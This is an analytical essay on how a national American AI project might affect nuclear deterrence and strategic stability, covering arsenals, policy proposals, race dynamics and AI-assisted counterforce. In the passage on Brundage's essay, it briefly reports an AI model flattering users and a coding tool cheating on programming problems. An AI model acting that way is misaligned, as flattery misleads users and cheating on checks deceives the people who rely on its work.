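# Would a National AI Project Strengthen or Weaken Nuclear Stability?

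## Nuclear deterrence, strategic stability and what a national AI project would be

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Since the 1960s, deterrence between Washington and Moscow has rested on mutually assured destruction (MAD), in which each side can destroy the other even after being struck first. Some American officials and writers now want a national AI project, a programme led or controlled by the state to build the most advanced artificial intelligence before China does. A large American lead in AI might discourage rivals from war, but it might also persuade them that their nuclear weapons will soon stop protecting them, which would give them a reason to attack, sabotage or rearm while they still can.

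### How mutually assured destruction works

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, gave the classic account of deterrence in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967). He said the United States deterred attack by keeping a reliable ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The aggressor also had to believe that the United States had this ability and would use it. According to McNamara, American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, with an average yield above one megaton, and 400 of them would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Even if a Soviet attack and Soviet defences had together stopped four out of five of those weapons, about 440 would still have arrived.

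Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. Strategists call the ability to retaliate in this way a second-strike capability. A disarming first strike removes that capability by destroying or disabling a rival's nuclear forces so thoroughly that the rival cannot retaliate.

Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, had warned a decade earlier that nobody should take survival for granted. A journalist of the time had argued that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, put the chance of any one of those bombers surviving on the ground at about one in a million, even with the aircraft dispersed and in very strong shelters. The essay lists six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must

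- operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents,
- survive the attack,
- make the decision to retaliate and communicate it,
- reach enemy territory,
- penetrate the enemy's air and missile defences,
- destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation.

An attacker can focus on whichever hurdle looks weakest. The third involves nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders nuclear use. A lead in AI could therefore matter even without more warheads, if it helped a state find hidden missiles, disrupt communications or intercept the remaining missiles. Specialists dispute whether AI could do any of this well enough.

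Under MAD, each side's safety depends partly on its own exposure. If neither government can escape retaliation, neither gains by starting a war. If one builds a missile shield, the other must wonder what it is for. McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967. A document collection from the National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused by the talk of destabilising missile defences. US policy was not wholly consistent either. McNamara's draft memorandum to President Johnson paired assured destruction with a second aim, "damage limiting", which meant using offensive and defensive forces to reduce the harm an enemy could do. An opponent cannot easily tell such forces from those intended for a disarming strike. Both superpowers kept seeking an advantage, so MAD is better understood as the situation they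 were in than as a policy they had both adopted.

### Strategic stability and the security dilemma

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or to build up its forces out of fear. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet experts divided it into crisis stability, which concerns the temptation to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability, which concerns the incentive to expand or change forces in peacetime. A stable balance removes the pressure to fight out of fear of what the other side will do, but states could still deliberately go to war over core interests, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*.

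Simple arithmetic shows where that pressure comes from. Suppose a leader believes with probability *p* that the enemy is about to strike. Let *S* be the damage the leader's country would suffer if the enemy struck first, and *F* the damage from enemy retaliation if it struck first itself. The expected damage from waiting is *p* × *S*, and the damage from striking is *F*, so striking looks better once *p* is greater than *F*/*S*. When the enemy's forces are secure, *F* is nearly as large as *S*. If *F* is 90 and *S* is 100, the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an attack before striking looked better. If a new technology cut *F* to 10, just over 10 per cent would be enough. The enemy can make the same calculation and will grow more nervous, which raises *p* again. The economist Thomas Schelling described this spiral in 1960 as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Real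 leaders do not decide by formula, and the calculation omits panic, bad advice and misread signals, most of which increase the danger.

A preemptive attack is one a state launches because it believes the other side is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's destruction of the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops had massed in Sinai and Israeli leaders expected war within days (historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked). A preventive attack is one a state launches because it expects to be weaker later, even if it sees no imminent threat. Japan, for example, went to war with the United States in December 1941 while an American embargo was draining its oil stocks and American shipyards were building a fleet it could not match. Fear of a rival's AI project would mostly create preventive motives, since the danger is some way off, but a project close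 to success during a crisis, such as one over Taiwan, could create both.

A government can set off these fears without meaning to. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. McNamara called the nuclear version an action-reaction phenomenon. *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967) argues that a heavy American missile defence would push Moscow to enlarge its offensive forces until they cancelled the benefit. The American and Soviet governments put this lesson in writing in a joint statement of June 1990 (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), which committed them to seek agreements that made forces more survivable and removed incentives for a nuclear first strike. They also promised measures against war arising from an "unexpected technological breakthrough".

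### The American, Russian and Chinese arsenals

No treaty now limits any of the three largest arsenals. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026, and China has never accepted a ceiling, as El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) notes. The best public estimates come from the Federation of American Scientists. The figures below are for the beginning of 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a page the Federation keeps updated.

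| State | Deployed warheads | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |

China's force differs in how it is stored as well as in size. China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). The figure of 34 deployed warheads is an upper estimate, which *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) bases partly on private remarks by American officials about submarine patrols. The same paper adds that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. It also says that deployed warheads, together with an early-warning system still in development, would strengthen China's second-strike capability.

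A crude calculation shows why a technical surprise would worry China more than Russia. An attack that destroyed 95 per cent of each country's stockpile would leave Russia with 220 warheads and China with 31, before missile defences intercepted any. Warheads in mountain stores, on trucks and in submarines are not equally easy to destroy, so the real margin could be wider or narrower.

The Pentagon expects China to pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which is possible but far from certain. Kristensen and colleagues observe that the projection seems to extend the growth rate of 2019 to 2023. They can reproduce even today's figure of about 620 only by assigning a large number of warheads to new silos. American forecasts have been too high before. A 1999 intelligence study projected more than 460 Chinese warheads by 2020, but the Pentagon's count that year was in the low 200s. China added only about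 20 warheads in 2025 and would have to build several times faster to reach 1,000 by 2030.

Nuclear diplomacy has restarted in a limited way. At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, as Tang (2026) reported in *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. The wording dates from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 Geneva summit. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* (2026) notes that the new statement set no timetable for talks and made no commitment to cut weapons.

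### AGI, superintelligence and the range of national projects

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all of them. The meanings of both terms shift because people tend to stop calling an ability "intelligence" once a computer has it, as happened with chess. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Superintelligence might give a state such an advantage, but a state that had it could still be unable to find a rival's nuclear-armed submarines.

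In December 2026 the strongest public models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Forecasters are watching next for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers, because such a system could speed up the development of its successors and turn a lead of months into a much larger one. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) reports that leading technologists warned in July that they might be close to automating AI research. Kimball, of the Arms Control Association, also expects self-improving systems in the near future but doesn't name a year.

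A national AI project is a programme led or controlled by a state to build the most advanced AI, with goals that include national power. Arrangements between governments and laboratories vary in how much control the state has. In the loosest, private companies own the models and sell services to the state. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and the companies kept their own staff, research plans and commercial customers. China's leading laboratories are also companies, but their government deliberately joins civilian technology to its defence industry. The Apollo programme of the 1960s is a model for an intermediate arrangement, in which a state agency set the goal and paid for it while contractors built most of the hardware. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs under army control, is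 a model for the tightest. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes its scientists as working in "monastic, state-imposed isolation", although a private chemical company, DuPont, built and ran the project's plutonium reactors.

A project's place on this range affects how a rival interprets it. Foreign governments can treat a company's new model as commerce, but they will find that harder with a secret programme whose stated purpose is national power. The difference is one of degree, because a government could take over a private laboratory's work in an emergency, and Chinese planners presumably know this.

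### Four links between an AI project and nuclear danger

Much writing on AI and nuclear risk concerns the use of AI in command and control, where Kristensen and Korda assume that it is still mainly used for support functions such as maintenance and training. A national project raises a different problem, which is how one state's lead affects another's confidence. Four things have to happen for such a project to end in an attack or an arms race. If any of them doesn't happen, the danger is smaller, and a lead might even improve stability, for example by giving the leading state better warning of attack and so less reason to act hastily.

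1. The project creates a lead, or the appearance of one. Money and secrecy might widen the gap between two countries, or bureaucracy might slow the research down. A lead in the laboratory is also not yet a military lead. Technologies with broad uses, such as electricity, took years or decades to spread, and a state's capacity to absorb them has often mattered more than who invented them. Appearances move faster, because a rival can react to an announcement.

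2. The lead threatens the rival's deterrent, or the rival thinks it does. Chinese military researchers have written that AI could help the United States locate the missiles on which Chinese retaliation depends, according to Clubic's summary of a *New York Times* investigation. Belief is enough to do harm here. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states with little confidence in their second-strike forces are the likeliest to use AI in dangerous ways, such as automating decisions that people should make.

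3. The rival can see this in time. In 1949 American and British aircraft caught radioactive debris from the first Soviet bomb test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe the result. The Modern War Institute essay doubts that anything like those filters will exist for superintelligence. A rival that cannot see the threshold may miss its chance to act. It may also act early, on suspicion, against a project that was nowhere near success.

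4. The rival chooses among attack, sabotage, an arms build-up, imitation and negotiation. These do very different things to stability. More missiles in more hiding places would damage arms-race stability, yet they could improve crisis stability by making a disarming strike hopeless. Sabotage might buy time at the risk of escalation, and imitation would give both states the same fears. Motives are hard to read from the outside: China has built some 320 new silos, but its arsenal had tripled by 2024, before an American national AI project was more than a proposal.

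## Proposals for an American national AI project, 2024 to 2026

The idea of an American state project to build superintelligence reached a wide audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had recently dismissed, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. Since then, a commission that advises Congress has recommended such a project, two consultants have drawn up plans for one, and the Trump administration has launched a research programme and a task force whose names suggest one. But the government has so far announced no attempt to build superintelligence under state control.

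### What the proposals ask for

Aschenbrenner's chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that Washington will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and that superintelligence will follow by about 2030. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. The researchers need not become government employees. Aschenbrenner expects something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between laboratories, cloud companies and the state, under a government chain of command. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this the largest peacetime nationalisation of industry in American history, which is a fair description of the change in control but less so of the change in ownership. Aschenbrenner presents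 the Project as a forecast, but the chapter also reads as advice because it calls the Project the only sane option.

Five months later the idea gained some official backing. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) put a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI at the top of its 32 recommendations. All twelve commissioners approved the report, though they can only advise. They defined AGI as a system that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence, so they too were in effect proposing to build superintelligence. They recommended measures including multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's top priority class, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders ahead of others.

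It is much less clear who would control the result. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on industry. But the government owned the wartime plants and the bombs, whereas a contract with an AI company could leave the finished model in private hands. The commission's public priorities a year later, listed in The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*, included a national quantum-computing goal for 2030 but no AGI project. One recommendation on the technology race with China is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether the commission dropped the idea or moved it there.

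*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes what such a project would need. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed more than 100 people over a year, including laboratory researchers, former intelligence officers and builders of data centres. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory, a finding that relies heavily on anonymous interviews. They argue that the United States has no lead over China until the laboratories are secure. Their project would have a new data centre designed for security from the start, and oversight comparable to the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They considered both nationalising the laboratories and putting them under contract.

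The Harrises also want the project to disrupt similar projects in rival countries from the start. Part of their passage on AI-powered "denial capabilities" is redacted in the published version. A Chinese official who read the rest would find an explicit plan, including sabotage, for a decisive and perhaps permanent American advantage, and would have little reason to regard it as defensive.

### What the government has set up

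Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* points out that the order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The mission has the more modest task of training AI models on federal scientific data and building agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy (2025) set the goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the mission's director, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI: "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering".

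Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, provides general leadership for Genesis, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, carries it out, according to Tech Policy Press. The most capable general models still belong to companies. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reported that when the department showed its platform in July 2026, the main attraction was a gateway that let scientists choose a frontier model and start work without a separate purchase. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, named Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the contributors.

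Genesis also has a far smaller budget than Aschenbrenner's Project. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies another $2.5 billion in computing time, model access and similar help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office. Aschenbrenner's plan includes a single computing cluster costing a trillion dollars, over a hundred times everything pledged to Genesis so far.

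A foreign analyst could still misread the Genesis Mission. The Energy Department also maintains the American nuclear stockpile, and the mission draws on national security sites as well as universities. In October 2026 the department began describing the work as "Super Intelligence (SI) for science" in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), which announced awards that brought the total to 297 projects. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* explains that Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their writing. The new label does not indicate how capable the systems are.

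The "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October takes its name from the same order. It is a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and it answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. Under its charter, it is also to review how agencies learn of hacks and other incidents, and to strengthen the federal response under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. These tasks do not include building a model. Clayton does share the racers' outlook, though, saying in an interview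 quoted in The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* that "the risk of not being first is high."

Several other measures in 2026 tied the companies more closely to the state. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records agreements in May with eight AI companies to put their systems on the military's classified networks. An order in June asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them, with the National Security Agency running classified tests. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) stresses that the scheme is voluntary. Parts of Aschenbrenner's Project are therefore being adopted through contracts and security reviews, without the merger that defined it. This makes it harder for Beijing to judge how far Washington controls the laboratories,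 because the official names exaggerate the state's role while classified work could conceal some of it.

### Why a wide lead might keep the peace

The proposals assume that a wide American lead would be safer than a narrow one, partly because it would be a stronger deterrent. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in 1973 that wars often begin because two governments disagree about which of them is stronger, and an overwhelming lead would leave little room for that disagreement. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could create a gap of that size, because vast numbers of AIs would do decades of military research in a few years.

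However, Saddam Hussein faced that gap and still refused to leave Kuwait. The coalition's technology won the war but did not prevent it, presumably because Saddam underestimated the advantage or thought Washington would not accept the consequences of using it. A lead in AI could discourage an adversary only if the lead were visible and its military value fairly obvious.

Aschenbrenner argues that with a lead of two months, neither government could risk slowing down, and each would rush towards systems far smarter than people while new weapons kept upsetting the military balance. With a lead of two years, the United States could pause for six months at a critical moment, or switch much of its computing power to alignment (the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend), and still finish first.

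Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China terms once China can see that it has lost. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and a ban on spreading the most dangerous technology. Close allies would join something like the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against each other. Other states would get a bargain modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with access to civilian benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

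Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar future in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of advanced chips, deny them to adversaries, turn the resulting lead into military superiority and share the benefits with states that stopped competing. With luck, this would produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. The events of 1991 support a narrower conclusion about nuclear stability. American predominance was tolerable then partly because it left mutually assured destruction intact. Moscow still had thousands of strategic warheads, so it could lose its empire without fearing that Washington would disarm it.

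Amodei's later writing is less optimistic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he was not confident that nuclear deterrence would hold against a state with far better AI. He also called it untenable to stop or even substantially slow development, and hoped instead that restricting China's access to chips would give democracies time to build more carefully. In September 2026, however, he called for a slowdown. Because he heads a company at the front of the race, his call suggests that the leaders did not yet have the room for caution that being ahead is supposed to provide.

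The argument is weakest for the period before the American lead is secure. To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing values the American terms at 70 if Washington keeps its word and at 10 if it doesn't, and believes with probability *q* that Washington will. Accepting is then worth 10 + 60*q*. If an attack or a campaign of sabotage now would be worth 40 on average, Beijing should accept only when *q* is above one half. If the American lead grows until an attack would be worth only 5, Beijing should accept even terms that it expects Washington to break. The example shows why an established lead could be stable while the approach to it was dangerous. During the approach, Beijing might still gain more from attacking than from accepting, and each American gain leaves Washington with less to lose by breaking its promises.

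Aschenbrenner largely concedes the point. He writes that at first "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous", and expects lagging states to have a limited time to disable the leader's computing clusters. He also believes that superintelligence could locate submarines and mobile launchers and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used, though specialists dispute this. If he is right, the United States would be promising not to interfere with a country it could disarm. If he is wrong, China would keep its deterrent and could safely refuse. The best open Chinese models are only months behind, so the American lead is closer to two months than to two years.

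### One national project or several laboratories

A wide lead does not require a single project, because several private companies could also be well ahead of China. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation Forethought describes as a rough note, compares the two arrangements. Forethought says that anyone very confident in centralisation is mistaken. Its best guess is that merging the laboratories would do more harm than good, mostly because one organisation close to the president would hold so much power. It could not tell which arrangement would do better against theft or in the race with China.

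A rival that steals a finished model immediately wipes out the lead. A national project could vet and monitor its staff, keep them in sealed government facilities and guard fewer separate systems. It would also attract heavier attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and a very large project could have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought suspects that centralisation would do more to keep models away from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the means and the strongest motive to steal them. The government could also impose strict security on several companies. A presidential memo of June 2026 moves in that direction by directing agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, according to GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026).

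It is also hard to say whether a state project would develop AI faster than separate companies would. Pooling the companies' chips would allow larger training runs, but a state project would bring more bureaucracy and fewer competing ideas. The history of the atomic bomb supports both expectations. After Albert Einstein's letter to Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, a government committee gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000, and took months to do so. Leo Szilard, who had drafted the letter, thought official sluggishness delayed the work by at least a year. But the full programme, launched in late 1941, produced a working bomb in under four years. China might respond to an American merger with one of its own and carry it out more efficiently. Both countries would then go faster, and the gap between them would stay the same or shrink.

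A merged project would also be a more rewarding target. Private data centres are already large and conspicuous, but an attacker who destroyed one company's site would leave the others working. If the best researchers and most of the chips were in one organisation, a single successful attack might set the United States back much further. Forethought mentions a blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, as another way China might try to slow a centralised project. Aschenbrenner expects the state to defend the data centres against sabotage and outright attack, and Dubach reads him as wanting nuclear deterrence to cover them. A nuclear threat might well discourage an attacker, but it would also mean that two countries could fight a nuclear war over a computing centre.

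Central control would also signal American intentions more clearly, since Beijing could no longer treat the work as commerce. An openly limited project, with published goals and foreign partners, might alarm Beijing less than a group of companies with undisclosed military contracts. But the existing proposals mostly lean towards secrecy and decisive advantage.

The best argument that a national project would improve stability is that it could let the United States make more credible promises about AI. Today no laboratory can bind its competitors or sign an arms-control agreement for the United States. The companies that met Trump in the autumn of 2026 signed an accord to police themselves, but it was voluntary, and a foreign government would be unwise to rely on it for its security. A president in charge of a single project could order a pause, open sites to inspection and agree to reciprocal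 limits with China. Some of this is possible without merging the laboratories. Forethought suggests that training any significantly more capable model could require a central body's approval, a rule that would also bind private companies.

A government that can stop its AI project can also restart it. Forethought observes that checks inside a single project would depend on government policy, so a later administration could remove them, whereas competition between companies does not need anyone's permission. The same worry applies to promises made to other countries. A government that had justified its project as a way to beat China would find a pause hard to defend at home, even with a comfortable lead. And if the first AGI project became a de facto world government, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises, there might be no outside power left to hold it to its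 agreements.

### Would a faster race be safer?

Two essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND, disagree about whether speed is itself a danger. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the worst period comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something transformative is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because much of the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters. On her view, a short race in which rivals could see each other's progress would leave less time for mistakes than a long one in which they couldn't.

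Kreps also expects AGI to help once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade or sanctions might escalate and how an adversary would interpret a threat. If rivals ran similar simulations with shared protocols, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She recognises that such systems could make mistakes, or reinforce a misunderstanding if leaders treated their output as neutral truth.

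The argument depends on Kreps's explicit assumption that governments and competing companies can see roughly how much computing power a developer is using and how well its models perform on published tests, though they need not see the code. She admits that a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, so she proposes small, verifiable steps. A secret project modeled on the Manhattan Project would violate her assumption, so her argument supports an open race among companies better than it supports most of the proposed national projects.

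Transparency can reduce the uncertainty that leads to accidental war, but it could also encourage a preventive attack by confirming a country's expectation of decline. If the published tests showed China that the United States was six months from a decisive advantage, China would be less confused but might have more reason to attack. The benefit of shortening the ambiguous period also depends on how long it would otherwise last. In 2025 Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which leaves a long period to shorten. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote the opposing essay, expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is closer to the truth, the period will be short without any extra acceleration.

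Brundage argues, using evidence from AI companies, that haste leads developers to cut corners. Outside testers used to have months with some new models, but by 2025 they typically had days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and Anthropic's coding tool sometimes cheated on programming problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. These commercial failures fall short of a nuclear crisis, but they show that developers under pressure release systems with faults that more testing might have caught. A national project would remove the rivalry between American laboratories but not the one with China, which developers could still use to justify haste.

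Brundage thinks the same habits could produce a "flash war" with military systems. The term comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading sent stock prices tumbling within minutes. Two countries' automated defences could react to each other in the same way and do serious damage before anyone in charge understood what was happening. He also fears that a state would feel compelled to attack if it believed its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this preemptive war, although it would be a preventive one. Washington and Moscow had years to develop their ideas about deterrence and build channels of communication, whereas the balance in AI could shift within weeks.

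Brundage agrees with Kreps that outsiders can estimate a country's computing power, since the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres use a great deal of electricity, but he doubts that this is enough. A company may rent a data centre in another country, the same chips can serve a chatbot or a weapons programme, and a better algorithm can get more out of the hardware without any change visible from outside. He would rather have governments agree on security standards, and on ways to check them, before a crisis frightens them into it, unlike Washington and Moscow, which set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis.

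## Whether AI could let one state disarm another's nuclear forces

Much of the hope and fear about a national AI project depends on whether Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. If he is, the leading country's rivals would have good reason to act before it gained that ability. If he is wrong, winning the AI race would not mean ruling the world, because a weaker state could still destroy the winner's cities (Goldstein and Salib, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, 2025).

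North Korea shows how much a small arsenal can protect a state. The United States and South Korea together have roughly a thousand times its economic output, yet they can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon compares a conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size and strength. A nuclear crisis is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that expects some of its warheads to survive an attack can keep accepting more risk.

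In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take that ability away: destroying the weapons before launch, disabling command and control, or intercepting the missiles that survive. They discussed the same three routes in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. They think nuclear deterrence will probably outlast advances in AI, and Fearon is more confident of this than they are. But the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued well before the recent advances that nuclear forces were becoming easier to destroy.

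### Finding and destroying the weapons

Missile silos are easy to find, so their safety depends on concrete and steel. Lieber and Press (2017) argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was eroding this protection and making mobile forces harder to hide. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.) Press's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports that the most advanced American ballistic missile of the mid-1980s had a typical miss distance of 183 metres, and that upgrades have since cut the effective figure to about 60. In 1985, two Minuteman warheads had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo. Today, two would have about a 96 per cent chance, not counting the latest improvement to their fuzes.

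If the same figure held for China's 320 or so new silos, an attack with 640 warheads would leave about 13 intact. A third warhead on each would reduce the expected number to two or three, but the attack would then use 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed. These estimates also depend on the missiles still being in their silos when the warheads arrive, and a government with good early warning could launch them first. AI would help the attacker less here than elsewhere because the attacker already knows where the silos are, though it might make missiles cheaper or more accurate.

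Greater accuracy would also reduce the number of civilians an attack kills. The radius within which a warhead can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive yield, so halving the miss distance lets an attacker use a warhead one-eighth as powerful. Very accurate warheads can also destroy their targets by exploding in the air, which creates little fallout. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) estimates that a precise attack might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, and he thinks governments have been willing to accept the lower number in other wars. That would weaken the moral inhibition against a first strike, but only for a leader who was sure there would be no retaliation.

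Russia and China also put missiles on trucks, which hide under bridges and in tunnels and move between concealed sites. Finding them is the kind of problem AI is good at. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and photographs of Chinese launchers on parade in Beijing could help train a system to recognise them. An attacker could bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so it would not need an exact position. A truck that drives at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 310 square kilometres 20 minutes after the last sighting. If faster analysis and faster missiles cut the time between sighting and strike to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 20 square kilometres, or less if the truck had to stay on roads.

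Most of the defender's countermeasures are cheap. Crews can put netting over roads, build decoy trucks, and move in short bursts at unpredictable times. Doubling a truck's speed would quadruple the area an attacker must search. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites overhead, at some risk of starting the war it wanted to avoid. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald finds that simple changes in how crews operate can protect mobile missiles today, and that technical countermeasures could do so into the near future. He criticises earlier studies for assuming crews would operate their launchers badly.

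Crews sometimes operate mobile launchers badly, and the forces hunting them rely on these mistakes. Press describes how the United States spent years watching Soviet forces in peacetime to learn their routes, timing and habits of communication. Fearon proposes that commanders choose each hiding place at random, for example by tossing a coin, so that a computer has no pattern to learn. This defeats prediction, but it doesn't hide a truck from a satellite that is watching it move, and a launcher still needs roads, fuel and maintenance.

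Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies listen for them instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far, and currents, the seabed and commercial shipping distort it or drown it out. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI could combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which may pick up the wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale would add satellites that send out laser pulses, which in clear weather might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres. He concedes that satellites would detect submarines only occasionally and that underwater drones would have to track them continuously.

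Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that even large numbers of drones could track submarines reliably. Most drones can't operate for long and have limited means of communicating in secret, and covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number. Some would have to operate in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A submarine's owner can also jam sensors or mislead them by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon relays a suggestion that, if submarines ever became easy to find in the open ocean, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior, Baikal and Qinghai, where hostile navies couldn't follow.

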